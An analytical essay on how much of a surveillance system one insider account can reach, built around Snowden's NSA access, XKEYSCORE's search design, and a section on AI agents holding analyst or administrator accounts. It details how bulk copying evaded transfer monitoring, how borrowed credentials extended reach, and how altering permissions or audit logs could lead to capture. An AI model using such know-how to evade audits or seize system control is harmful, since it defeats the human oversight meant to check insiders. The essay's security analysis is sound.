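# How much of a surveillance system one insider account can reach, and what this suggests about AI

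## What does it mean for one account to have broad access?

Staff at intelligence agencies carry out surveillance through computer accounts, and some of these accounts give access to far more than any single task requires. In computer security, an insider is a person or program that acts through access the organisation has granted, and the damage an insider can do depends heavily on how much the account can reach. If someone turns one account against the agency, how much of its surveillance system can they get into?

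An account's reach is everything it can read, search, order or change. Most public evidence about reach concerns the United States. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large store of secret documents, some of which describe XKEYSCORE, a tool for searching intercepted communications. In a few cases, nicknamed LOVEINT, analysts used their access to spy on lovers.

### What the agencies collect and share

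Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, is intelligence that an agency gathers by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work in the United States. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* lists communications systems, radars and weapons systems as typical sources, and describes the mission as limited to international terrorists and to foreign powers, organisations and persons. A presidential order forbids the agency to collect, keep or pass on information about Americans except under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. These rules are largely about purpose, which is hard for a machine to check because a search for a phone number looks much the same whether the user is investigating a foreign general or looking up a former girlfriend.

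An account at one intelligence agency may give access to material another agency collected, because partner agencies share material. The NSA's partners in the Five Eyes alliance are Britain's GCHQ, Canada's CSE, New Zealand's GCSB and the Australian Signals Directorate. The Australian directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) traces the alliance to a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, which Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information, allows for such sharing by requiring American agencies to protect a foreign government's information at least as well as that government does.

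Seniority is a poor guide to who can see what in signals intelligence. A junior technician may have access to everything on a server. Yet no Australian prime minister saw the text of the UKUSA intelligence-sharing agreement, which Australia formally joined in 1956, until Gough Whitlam insisted on it in 1973.

### Clearances and permissions

A security clearance is a government's judgment that a person can be trusted with such material. The President's Review Group, a panel that reported to President Obama in December 2013, described how American agencies make that judgment. The applicant names twenty or more contacts, and an investigator interviews them and tries to interview neighbours. Some agencies add a polygraph test for the highest of the three levels (Secret, Top Secret, and Top Secret with access to "sensitive compartmented information"). In October 2012 about 4.9 million people held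 a clearance, 1.4 million of them at Top Secret, and more than a million of the holders worked for contractors. Clearances were rarely revoked; the NSA revoked 0.3 per cent in the 2012 fiscal year. That may reflect good initial vetting, but the group suspected that it also reflected weak vetting afterwards, since even the highest clearances were reviewed only every five years, and in the meantime many agencies might not learn of a bankruptcy or an arrest.

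Formally, a security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions: an agency has found the person eligible, and the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a "need-to-know". A need-to-know is a determination that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function. The NSA also requires training in the privacy rules for access to intelligence.

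A permission belongs to an account and determines what that account can do, such as open a particular folder or database or run a particular command. Colleagues with the same clearance can have quite different permissions. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), some of Snowden's co-workers could access information that he could not.

The Review Group found that permissions often depended on a person's clearance, when ideally they would depend on whether the person needed each item for their work. Staff could therefore read other material at their clearance level even if it was unrelated to their work. An analyst who studies Africa rarely needs sensitive reports on Latin America, yet the systems of the day distributed such reports widely. The main exception was the compartment, a body of secret information open only to people approved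 for that subject. But agencies often defined compartments by the method of collection and paid less attention to the harm that disclosing the contents would do, so a damaging document could sit outside any compartment.

The distinction between clearance and permission matters most when an account is misused, because a computer can check the account's permissions but not the user's loyalty. Agencies had long assumed that anyone on a classified network was reliable because they had passed extensive vetting. The Review Group pointed out two flaws in this assumption. Some people with the highest clearances turn out to be untrustworthy, and an intruder may get in and assume the identity of an authorised user. In both cases, the computer still allows everything the account has permission to do.

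### The analyst and the administrator

An analyst usually searches the agency's data through a tool that offers only certain databases and kinds of search. For most purposes, the analyst can't reach anything else. A system administrator runs the servers, storage and accounts that the tool depends on. Administrators don't need to know what an intercepted call was about, but they must be able to repair the system that holds it.

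That work calls for privileged access. According to an August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, an NSA policy issued that January defined this as "a higher level of access" than someone needs for the ordinary running and use of a system. The definition doesn't specify how much higher, so we can't tell from the label "privileged" how much of the agency an account exposes. An administrator who looks after one office's file server has far less reach than one who manages accounts for a whole site, and the NSA itself sorts its administrators into tiers according to their tasks.

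### Four levels of reach

Executive Order 13526 defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". That definition works for stored documents, but people can also direct a surveillance system to collect new data, or modify the system, so a measure of reach has to cover more than knowledge. Access can be divided into four levels: reading documents about surveillance, querying collected data, tasking new collection, and altering the system itself. To illustrate the difference, suppose that an invented phone number, 555-0142, belongs to a foreign arms broker.

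Someone with a read-only account can open reports, manuals, presentations and lists of programmes. They may come across a report that quotes the broker's calls, or a slide that explains which telephone networks in the broker's country the agency can intercept. If they leak either one, the broker will change phones, and so may many other people. But these documents are fixed, so they do not show whom the broker rang last night unless an analyst has already written it up.

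A query searches data that the agency has already collected. The analyst enters 555-0142 as a selector, which is a phone number, e-mail address or other identifier used to query or task. The tool returns the calls and messages that the agency holds under that number, including some that no colleague has looked at. If the agency has never intercepted the broker's network, the search returns nothing, whatever permissions the analyst has.

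Tasking is an order to start collecting the communications of a chosen target. An account that can task can add 555-0142 to the selectors that the collection equipment picks out, and the system then starts collecting the broker's calls. Tasking therefore changes what later queries can find, whereas a query only searches what has already been collected. The law also limits whom an agency may target, which gives the agency good reason to require a second person's approval before collection starts. Official statistics also separate the two activities. When the ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which covers surveillance during 2025, it listed the number of foreign targets under one major surveillance law separately from the number of search terms relating to Americans.

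Altering the system means changing its software, its stored records or its rules. Someone with this access could delete the broker's calls or insert false ones, and an analyst who later searched for 555-0142 would get a wrong answer. The executive order calls the property at risk "integrity", which means that nobody has modified or destroyed the information, whether by accident or on purpose. The same person might also be able to change other people's permissions or the audit log, which records what each account did so that others can check it.

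An account at a higher level need not have all the powers of the levels below it. An agency can keep searching and collection in separate programs with separate lists of approved accounts, so that an analyst approved only for searching can query 555-0142 but not order collection on it. An administrator may be able to shut down a database without being able to read it. The Review Group wanted more of this separation. It recommended special clearances that would let technical staff do their jobs without exposure to sensitive material, and software that would keep the contents of files from administrators. These recommendations suggest that the separation was often missing in 2013. Snowden's career also doesn't fit a simple ranking of levels. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he gained access to more documents when he left administration for an analyst's job.

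Altering differs from the other kinds of access because whoever controls permissions may be able to grant them, and so gain the other kinds too. How far this goes depends on checks that the administrator does not control, such as an audit log kept by someone else or a rule that sensitive actions need two authorised people (two-person control).

The levels also don't rank how much harm an account can do. Reading is the most limited level, but a person who can only read may still copy thousands of documents. A single query may do the agency no damage and still ruin the life of the person whose number was searched.

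### Access and capture

Even an account with access at all four levels would not put its holder in control of the agency. Capturing a surveillance system means controlling it so that it serves the captor instead of its owner. Someone who looks up 555-0142 for private reasons uses the system for a few seconds, but it otherwise keeps working for the government. A captor would have to keep control after the owner noticed, or make sure the owner never noticed. The owner can close the account, restore damaged records from copies, have the holder arrested and, as a last resort, switch off the machines.

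Staff are another obstacle. The NSA says its raw material is often in foreign languages, protected by codes and technically complex, and it credits its results to linguists, mathematicians, analysts and engineers. Someone who seized the databases but lost these people would still have the old intercepts, but would become less able to make sense of new ones. Software that could do their work would weaken this obstacle, which is one reason AI matters here. The four partner agencies would also still be running their own systems.

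Capture can be partial, though. Somebody who altered the system so that nothing about the phone number 555-0142 reached an analyst would control a small part of it, possibly for a long time. The right kind of access is a step towards capture, and how close it comes has to be established case by case.

### Why agencies widened access

Broad access is partly a deliberate effort to help agencies share information. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission blamed the failure to prevent the attacks partly on too little sharing. The NSA had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, in January 2000. It did not distribute the information, and others could have asked for it but didn't. The commission thought need-to-know rules invited such failures because they assume that somebody can tell in advance who will need a given fact. It called for a "need-to-share"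 culture and for databases that staff could search across agency lines. Congress then passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which, according to the Center for Public Integrity, required action to make terrorism-related information easier to share.

The commission's plan included limits on sharing. It separated the substance of a report from the sources and methods behind it, controlled access to particular data within the network, and recorded every query in an audit trail. Sharing seems to have expanded faster than the controls. By 2013 the Review Group judged that need-to-share had in some settings gone too far or been widely misunderstood, and that it increased the threat from insiders. It proposed "Work-Related Access", under which people would get the information their role requires, but not information that merely interests them. Snowden took documents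 from two networks, one of which served the whole intelligence community.

Executive Order 13526 retains both aims. It requires a need-to-know, and it directs agencies to make information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to those who qualify. These aims conflict because an analyst who connects facts from two agencies relies on the same permissions as an insider who steals those facts. Restricting the account to prevent theft also limits what the analyst can connect.

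### When the account holder is an AI agent

President Trump issued a directive in June 2026 to speed the adoption of AI across the US national security agencies and to update the policies that govern it (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The directive also seeks deeper partnerships with AI companies and orders agencies to guard advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

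An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools and accounts. An agent with an analyst's account can query whatever the analyst could, and one with an administrator's account can alter whatever the administrator could. The commission's case for sharing information applies especially strongly to an agent, because a program that can read everything is most useful when it is allowed to. But an agent can't be cleared the way a person is. Executive Order 12968, issued by President Clinton, bases eligibility on an investigation of the employee's background, and a model has no neighbours to interview or credit record to check. An agency would have to find other grounds for trusting the agent, or else rely on limiting what its account can do.

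## How much could Snowden reach?

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA's centre in Hawaii for about fourteen months before he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. He spent the first year as a system administrator and the last seven weeks as an analyst, employed by a contractor in both jobs. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review, which is hostile to him. Parts of it remain secret, and critics have found errors in it. But Snowden, his last supervisor and several officials have described the same events, and their accounts of his access overlap a good deal.

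### The administrator's account

At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to Hawaii as one of Dell's field system administrators. He had done similar work on NSA contracts since 2009, first for Perot Systems and then for Dell, which bought Perot. His office was in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground complex from the Second World War where the technical staff had stayed after most of their colleagues moved to a new building. His job included moving large numbers of files between the servers NSA Hawaii used to share documents.

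His later supervisor at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said in The Cipher Brief that such a post potentially gave access to at least some of the agency's workstations, servers and network devices, as well as shared drives and the back end of some databases. It did not give access to raw signals intelligence (intercepts that no analyst has yet evaluated).

Many of the documents Snowden leaked were open to far more people than the administrators. Two officials told NPR (2013) that the slides, memoranda, reports and court orders had all been in one file-sharing area of the NSA's internal website, which anyone with a Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive compartmented information could open. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, gave Congress a similar explanation in June 2013, calling these areas "public web forums" that grew out of the push to share information after 9/11 (The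 Washington Times, 2013). He said they held papers on how the agency operates, not necessarily what it had collected. With his clearance, Snowden would therefore have had access to much of this material in any post, but his job as an administrator gave him a reason to handle it in bulk.

Snowden's memoir, *Permanent Record*, gives a more specific account. According to a detailed and unfriendly *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), he was the only employee of Hawaii's Office of Information Sharing, and his boss approved a system he had proposed, called Heartbeat, which continually looked for new documents and copied them in full. Its official purpose was to give Hawaii its own copies in case it lost the cable to headquarters. Heartbeat drew on NSANet, the agency's internal network; JWICS, a Top Secret network for the whole intelligence community; and the networks of the CIA and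 the FBI. Snowden writes that nearly everything he later gave to journalists came to him through Heartbeat. The committee's published text does not mention the system, but its account of the downloading is partly redacted, so outsiders can't confirm his version. If he is right, the NSA had approved much of the copying and was mistaken only about its purpose.

In September 2010, Dell tried to place Snowden on a CIA contract, but the CIA refused him access to its information because of a still-redacted entry in the government's shared database of clearances. Two years later, by his own account, he was gathering CIA documents from Hawaii, because the refusal didn't block his access to what the CIA put on networks that others could read.

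Compartments protected some documents, but only as long as people stored them in the right place. One compartment covered STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush set up after 9/11. In a 2019 interview recounted in the book review, Snowden said that somebody from the NSA inspector general's office had left a draft report about the programme on a less secure system in Hawaii. Snowden found the draft while running a search for misplaced material to help another team. He was supposed to delete it, but he read it first. An agency needs someone to clear up such mistakes, and that person is likely to see some of what the compartment is meant to hide.

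### Colleagues' drives and credentials

The committee found that Snowden also went beyond what his job required. He used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copied what interested him. He looked for files on hiring and promotion on the drives of people who were deciding on a job he had applied for. He also took personal information about thousands of government employees and contractors. The committee says he passed a recruitment test because he had found the test and its answers among the documents he had taken. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, doubts that story. He pointed out in a rebuttal for The Century Foundation that the NSA gives this test to new military recruits, and that Snowden was a certified engineer with years of experience.

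Snowden asked several co-workers for their security credentials to get past the limits of his own account, according to the committee. The NSA gave Congress details of one case in February 2014, as MPR News reported in *NSA: Snowden didn't act alone*. A civilian employee had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate to reach classified information on NSANet. Snowden also obtained the man's password without his knowledge and used it to gain even greater access. The employee lost his clearance and resigned. A military employee and a contractor also lost their access, for lapses the NSA did not specify.

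Snowden has denied stealing any passwords or tricking "an army of co-workers", and his memoir doesn't address the accusation. The resignation makes at least one case hard to dismiss. It is not publicly known how many colleagues were involved or which documents he got through them. There was no reliable check that the person using a credential was its owner, so Snowden's reach included whatever his more trusting colleagues could open. An agency therefore can't measure an insider's reach from one account's permissions alone.

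### Why the transfers looked normal

The committee dates the first mass downloads to 12 July 2012, a few weeks after an NSA manager rebuked Snowden over an e-mail dispute. The downloads set off no alert. His legitimate work involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so the quantities he copied did not look abnormal. Officials told NPR that he had also been assigned to move especially sensitive documents to a more secure place, and that people saw him doing it.

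Colleagues noticed how much data Snowden was storing, but each time he had a reasonable explanation because of his job. At some point in 2012, another administrator saw that his personal drive was using far more space than most and asked him about it. He gave an explanation that fitted his duties. According to the memoir, he also received a complaint that he had exceeded his storage quota, so he suggested sharing his collection with colleagues, and that suggestion led to Heartbeat.

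Monitoring for unusually large transfers works badly against someone whose job routinely involves them. The committee named some fairly simple measures that it thought would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of bulk-copying software, kept removable media away from staff who didn't need it, and required two-person control for transfers onto such media. The last measure seems the best fit for his case, because a second person can ask where the data is going, which the size of a transfer doesn't reveal. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, also acknowledged to senators that the Hawaii site lacked the level of security at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade.

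Snowden's account was one of many with such authority. Alexander told Congress that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, with that level of authority "in certain sections". Given that qualification, the figure doesn't prove that all of them could have assembled Snowden's collection, but it does mean that the agency had to worry about a whole class of accounts.

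### Seven weeks as an analyst

Snowden wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and to the film-maker Laura Poitras the following month. At the end of March 2013 he left Dell for Booz Allen and became an analyst at the NSA centre that helps to defend American military networks. He later told the *South China Morning Post* that he took the post because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. According to the committee, he removed many of the documents that the new job gave him access to.

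It also gave him, for the first time, an analyst's tools for searching intercepts. How much he could reach with them is disputed. Snowden told Gellman, Tate and Soltani (2014), for their *Washington Post* investigation *NSA-Intercepted Data of Innocent Bystanders Far Outnumber Targeted Names*, that he had "unusually broad" access to raw intercepts because his role covered collection both inside the United States and overseas. He said he could search stored content and order new collection without prior approval of his search terms. His supervisor recalls that Snowden had only a standard analyst's access, that his team in Hawaii was not authorised to use data from PRISM, the programme that collects from American internet companies, and that he asked twice how he could get it. The two accounts do not wholly conflict, because a standard analyst's access may itself have been very broad.

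Two auditors checked Snowden's searches. His supervisor thinks they would have noticed nothing wrong, because they reviewed queries of intercepted communications, while Snowden was copying presentations, drafts and finished reports from outside that system. Different controls covered those documents.

The supervisor also raised the possibility that the NSA had not withdrawn all of Snowden's administrator privileges between his leaving that post on a Friday and starting as an analyst the following Monday. Nobody has confirmed this. Analysts normally have no administrator rights, and the supervisor thought it extremely dangerous to combine the two. The committee did establish that Snowden could still get into his old workplace, a twenty-minute drive from his new one, and that he went back after hours to take documents out, although he had no work left to do there. Somebody should have reviewed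 what access he still needed when he changed jobs.

On 15 May Snowden asked for two weeks' unpaid leave for medical reasons, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. The leave ended on 31 May. Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first story. By then, almost eleven months had passed since the mass downloading began.

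### How many documents?

The committee says Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from NSANet and JWICS, a figure based on the intelligence agencies' assessment. By 19 August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of them, or fewer than 1,500. According to the committee, the vast majority of the documents he removed concerned military, defence and intelligence matters and had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy.

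Other counts are much lower. Techdirt's *NSA Still Has No Idea How Many Documents Snowden Took* reports two early ones. Greenwald suggested 60,000 to 70,000, and Ewen MacAskill, who also met Snowden in Hong Kong, said 60,000. In October 2013 Alexander said Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 documents with reporters, according to Reason's *NSA: Snowden May Have Leaked up to 200,000 Files*. Two months later officials were citing 1.7 million, which The Register (2015) used released memos to trace to talking points for politicians. Snowden told *Wired* that he had taken far fewer. Softpedia's *Snowden Says NSA Still Hasn't Figured Out what Files He Took* recounts that he tried to leave traces so investigators could tell which files he had copied and which he had only viewed.

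Much of the gap arises because people were counting different things. The journalists counted what they had received, and the officials counted what Snowden had opened. After he retired, Alexander conceded that nobody knew what Snowden took. The agency could count accurately only what Snowden "touched" and might have downloaded, which was more than a million documents. The larger numbers rested on an assumption, though Greenwald, writing in The Intercept (2014), went too far in taking Alexander's concession as proof that they were fabricated. Michael Flynn, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. The journalist Charlie Savage explained in The New York Review of Books that the 1.5 million were essentially the files that Snowden's search program had indexed.

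The total also leaves out 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an army message system. emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* reasonably concludes that he must have downloaded much that he never meant to leak, since blank documents are of no use to journalists.

The 1.5 million figure is therefore close to an upper limit on what Snowden took, and is more useful as a measure of what he could reach. If the investigators attributed the activity correctly, he could open at least that many documents, and presumably others that he never touched. He may have reached some of them through colleagues' credentials. The NSA's chief technology officer said in September 2013 that the agency had "an extremely good idea" of what data Snowden had accessed. That fits with Alexander's later admission if the agency's records were good at showing what someone had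 opened but not what they had removed.

### How far to trust the committee

Over two years, the committee's staff requested hundreds of documents, attended dozens of briefings and visited Snowden's last two workplaces. To avoid interfering with any future trial, they did not interview Snowden or anyone else whom the Justice Department had identified as a possible witness. Instead of interviewing his co-workers and supervisors at the NSA, they spoke to intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those people. When The Intercept covered the full review in December 2016, it described the evidence as interviews with co-workers, which makes it sound more direct than it was.

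Snowden dismissed the review as full of "obvious falsehoods". He rejected its claim that he was in contact with Russian intelligence, which he said relied on a mistranslated remark by a Russian official. The Intercept, two of whose founders had received his documents, noted that much of the explanation of how he took them was still secret. Gellman had already attacked the committee's earlier summary on points that he could check. The summary stated that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency, but Gellman had seen a test report and diploma number. It also stated that Snowden left the army with shin splints, whereas Gellman had seen a diagnosis of stress fractures in both legs. Gellman acknowledged that he had a stake in the argument, but these objections were based on specific records, and the full review acknowledged some of the contrary evidence in its notes.

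The errors concern Snowden's life story, and they cast doubt on the committee's fairness more than on its description of the networks. Three years before the committee reported, officials told NPR about the shared files and the assigned transfers, and Snowden's memoir later supported both. Claims that come only from the committee, such as the search for hiring files, need more caution.

### The intercepted conversations

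For about a year, officials maintained that whatever documents Snowden had taken, he had not obtained the communications that the NSA intercepts under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). "They didn't touch the FISA data," Alexander told a *New Yorker* reporter in the spring of 2014. That July, Gellman and colleagues revealed that Snowden had given them a large quantity of these communications.

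The files held roughly 160,000 e-mail and instant-message conversations and 7,900 documents from more than 11,000 online accounts. The NSA had collected them between 2009 and 2012 through PRISM and through Upstream, which intercepts data crossing American network junctions. Nine in ten of the account holders were not targets, but had written to a target or been in the same chat room. Nearly half the files contained names or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. Analysts had masked more than 65,000 of these references, but the reporters found almost 900 other e-mail addresses that they could link to Americans. The files also included medical records, school transcripts and more than 5,000 private photographs. One Australian woman, whose former boyfriend had gone looking for the Taliban, appeared in over 800 pages of correspondence with him.

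Robert Litt, the intelligence director's general counsel, replied that Alexander and others had been talking only about "raw" intelligence, and that nothing the *Post* had shown him indicated that Snowden had got round the controls on it. Litt seems to be right on this narrow point. Gellman (2014) explained in a follow-up, *How 160,000 intercepted communications led to our latest NSA story*, that the 22,000 files came from a repository at Kunia shared by analysts who worked on Southeast Asia. Those analysts had selected the material from a much larger store at headquarters, evaluated it and masked American identities by hand, so it was no longer raw.

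Alexander's broader denial was wrong, however. Snowden had obtained the contents of private conversations collected under FISA, and it made little difference to the people in them that an analyst had read the messages first. The supervisor's statement that Snowden never had access to PRISM data may be accurate about the permissions he was supposed to have, but he still obtained PRISM data. Snowden said his role as an analyst entitled him to see intercepts. He may instead have used an older permission, since the repository was at the site where he had been an administrator. No published record shows which one he used.

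The selection that Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, was able to give the *Post* was still a small part of the programme. Gellman counted 1,257 targets in it, whereas the government reported 89,138 under the same law for 2013 alone, about seventy times as many. But according to the *Post*, no court, congressional committee or other official overseer had examined a comparably large sample of what the NSA collects.

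Handing over the files exposed the harm to people's privacy but also added to it. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes called the handover "a massive civil liberties violation" because Snowden had given strangers' private messages to a reporter with only trust to protect them. Gellman replied that the public could not judge this kind of surveillance without evidence of what it collected. He said the newspaper restricted access to the files and quoted no conversation without the speaker's consent.

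### What he could order or change

Snowden obtained most of his material through the first level of reach, reading. It was largely documents about programmes, and even the intercepted conversations were ones that other analysts had already collected and stored.

As an analyst, Snowden could also query stored data, but it is unclear whether he could task the system to collect more. In June 2013 he said on video that he could "wiretap anyone", even a president, if he had their personal e-mail address. International Business Times' *XKeyscore* presents this claim alongside officials' denials. DVIDS's *NSA Director: Security Leaks Have Done Great Harm* records a senator asking Alexander whether Snowden could have tapped virtually any American's calls or e-mails. "False," Alexander answered. "I know of no way to do that." Neither man is an ideal witness, since Snowden had reasons to stress the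 system's danger and Alexander's later denial about the FISA data turned out to be wrong. They may also have meant different things, because searching stored messages is not the same as a live wiretap. No public evidence shows that Snowden ever ordered surveillance of anybody. The difference between what the rules allowed and what XKEYSCORE would accept depends on how that tool works.

Snowden could alter some NSA systems but not others. In June 2012 he installed a routine software update on a group of classified servers that supported NSA field sites. The update crashed the servers and cut several sites off from the network. An administrator in Hawaii could therefore disrupt work well beyond his own office, even by accident. But according to Alexander, administrators like him could not open the database of Americans' phone records, because that required specific certificates. Snowden's copying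 did not stop the NSA from using its system, and no published account shows him falsifying intercepts, changing what the agency collected or locking anyone out.

Snowden probably did not know everything he had copied. The committee thought it likely that even he could not say what was in all 1.5 million documents. He fled 311 days after the first mass download, so reading them all would have meant about 4,800 documents a day. Even the journalists' figure of 60,000 documents would have meant reading nearly 200 a day while also working. Snowden at first said that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed. When the comedian John Oliver pressed him in 2015 on whether he had read them all, he would say only that he understood what he had turned over.

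## What can one analyst search through XKEYSCORE?

Snowden's claim that he could "wiretap anyone" rests largely on XKEYSCORE. Most of the internet traffic that analysts search with it comes from surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, whose rules let the NSA collect in bulk without a warrant (The New York Times, *Privacy Watchdog Board's Secret Report on N.S.A. System Fell Short, Member Says*, 2021). Most of the public technical detail comes from slides and manuals that Snowden gave to journalists, the latest of which date from 2013.

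### From the cable to the search result

A cluster of servers at a field site receives a constant flow of traffic from fibre-optic cables and other sources. Software there splits the traffic into sessions, each one an exchange between computers, such as a visit to a website. It then indexes the details that analysts are likely to search for, including e-mail addresses, phone numbers, file names and logins. These details are called metadata, as opposed to the content of a message.

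The software also tests each session against sorting rules, which The Intercept described in 2015. Some rules assign a session to a single category, such as a web-mail login. Others add tags, and a session can have any number of them. When an Arabic speaker logged in to Yahoo Mail, for example, the system filed the session as a Yahoo login and tagged it for Arabic language settings. Analysts at the NSA and its partner agencies wrote the rules, and by 2010 there were almost 10,000.

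The site keeps all this traffic, including its content, in its own database. The NSA's *XKS Intro* (2008), an internal slide presentation, calls the database a "rolling buffer", meaning that new traffic continually replaces the oldest.

An analyst can search remotely, using an ordinary web browser. Greenwald (2013) reports in The Guardian that, to find somebody's emails, the analyst enters an address, a period of time and a justification into a form. The central server passes the query to the field sites and each site searches its own database, so "one query scans all sites", in the words of the NSA's slides. The analyst then chooses which results to open.

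The NSA left the data at the sites because there was too much of it to send elsewhere. It could have saved space by keeping only traffic that matched known selectors, but its engineers thought this gave them "only a very limited capability", since people do so much on the web without identifying themselves. They wanted analysts to be able to start from something odd and work back to a person. Their examples included a target speaking German in Pakistan and anyone using encryption.

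This design makes querying harder to distinguish from tasking. Suppose the arms broker, still unknown to the agency, sent an e-mail last night with the phone number 555-0142 in the signature. A system that collects only for listed selectors would have missed the message. XKEYSCORE indexed every phone number in the sessions it processed, even those in signatures and address books, so an analyst who learned the number this morning could still find the message if it had passed a field site. Analysts could therefore find the communications of people no one had chosen as targets.

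### How much there was to search

NSA slides put XKEYSCORE at about 150 sites in 2008, with over 700 servers on one slide and over 500 on another. The sites were in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Britain, Spain, Russia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Japan and many other countries. The Intercept's *XKEYSCORE* (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015), which draws on 48 newly published documents, reports that as of 2009 the sites kept content for three to five days and metadata for 30 to 45 days. Some sites took in more than 20 terabytes a day.

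A site that received 20 terabytes a day and kept the content for three to five days would hold 60 to 100 terabytes at any moment. But the busiest sites apparently couldn't keep content that long. According to an NSA document that Greenwald quotes, some sites could store that daily amount "for as little as 24 hours", so they would have held only about 20 terabytes. Heavy traffic therefore gave analysts less time to search the content. Multiplying any of these figures by 150 could overstate the size of the whole system, because most sites may have received far less.

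An analyst could search nearly everything in XKEYSCORE, but it held far too many records for one person to read. During one 30-day period in 2012, the system collected and stored at least 41 billion records, or nearly 1.4 billion a day. A record is not a person or even necessarily a message, and one visit to a website may produce several. But someone who looked at one record every second, without sleeping, would need about 1,300 years to get through that month's records. The NSA warned its analysts that a search of all the content would return too much to sift, and advised them to narrow it down with metadata first.

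The short storage times also mattered less because analysts could save whatever interested them. One database for saved content, Pinwale, could keep it for up to five years. Internet phone calls could go to another, NUCLEON, which had more than 8,000 users around the world and took in 700,000 voice, fax and video files a day. Long after the field sites had overwritten the originals, an analyst could still reach messages that a colleague had saved.

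An analyst's searches could yield the means of getting into systems that the NSA did not run, although breaking into them was a separate step. XKEYSCORE captured user names and passwords as they crossed the network, and the NSA's hacking division used them. XKEYSCORE also gave NSA and GCHQ hackers access to the e-mail accounts of employees at Gemalto, a SIM card maker from which the two agencies stole encryption keys.

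Britain, Canada and New Zealand also had access to XKEYSCORE, and New Zealand used it to spy on candidates to lead the World Trade Organization. In 2013 NSA analysts used it to obtain the UN Secretary-General's talking points before a meeting with President Obama. Official operations like these make an auditor's job harder, because a diplomat's name in the search log is not by itself a warning sign. The auditor has to know why the analyst ran the search, and may have only the analyst's own justification to go on.

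### Could Snowden wiretap anyone from his desk?

Snowden qualified his claim in the same interview. In the wording published by Democracy Now!, he said just before making it that not all analysts could target everything, and that what an analyst could pick up depended on "the range of the sensor networks" and the analyst's own authorities. He still said that his own "authorities" extended to a federal judge.

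Officials rejected this claim. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said Snowden was lying and that what he described was "impossible". Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, told The Daily Beast that the claim was "absolutely outrageous" and that Snowden "was not a collector". The former officials in that article were responding to the idea that a system administrator could eavesdrop on Americans, but Snowden told The Guardian that he had permission to use XKEYSCORE in his later job as an analyst.

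According to MPR News' *Obama defends NSA secret data gathering; Snowden mocks Cheney* (2013), Snowden later explained his claim by describing analysts who could query raw signals intelligence, so he seems to have had searching in mind. In *The Nuts and Bolts of XKEYSCORE*, the security expert Schneier (2015) thought "wiretap" was a fair word for that because a query could return the recorded traffic itself, which made it "effectively a retrospective wiretap".

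The search form seems to have accepted any address. According to Greenwald, neither a court nor anyone at the NSA reviewed a search before it ran, and Marquis-Boire and colleagues found no sign of prior approval in their documents. Standing queries, which run repeatedly, did go through approval, as did new sorting rules. Schneier presumed that this was to protect the servers from overload. He attributed the lack of advance approval for single searches to analysts expecting immediate answers.

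The NSA's *Press Statement on 30 July 2013* defended XKEYSCORE by saying that only staff who needed it for their assigned tasks could use it, and that they had to complete training first and repeat it regularly. The agency said the system could limit what each analyst did according to the source of the collection and the analyst's responsibilities. "Not every analyst can perform every function," it said, and every search was "fully auditable". *Joint Statement by HPSCI Chairman Mike Rogers and Ranking Member* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2013) repeated the point about auditing and added that the program did not target American citizens.

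Schneier, by contrast, saw no access controls in the leaked documents. That is probably too strong, since training slides need not mention every control. But limits by role and source don't settle Snowden's claim, because they determine which collections an account can search, not whom an analyst can search for in them. An analyst with access to the traffic from one cable could type in a judge's address as easily as a foreign general's. Kurt Opsahl, general counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded from the documents that nothing technical stopped an analyst from running a forbidden query. The NSA mentioned "technical" checks against deliberate misuse but didn't say what they were.

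The rules restricted analysts much more than the search form did. American law required an individual court order to target an American, and an NSA directive, USSID 18, limited what analysts could do with Americans' communications. According to training materials, even a search for all iPhone users would break the directive because it would inevitably bring in Americans, and both the user and the auditor were responsible for compliance. If Snowden meant by "authorities" that he had legal permission to read a judge's e-mail, he was wrong.

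The data might also have been missing. The search could find a judge's e-mail only if the message had crossed a field site in the past few days or somebody had saved it. A message between two American towns might never leave the country, although the internet sometimes routes domestic mail abroad. If the judge had encrypted the message, the analyst might have found it but been unable to read it.

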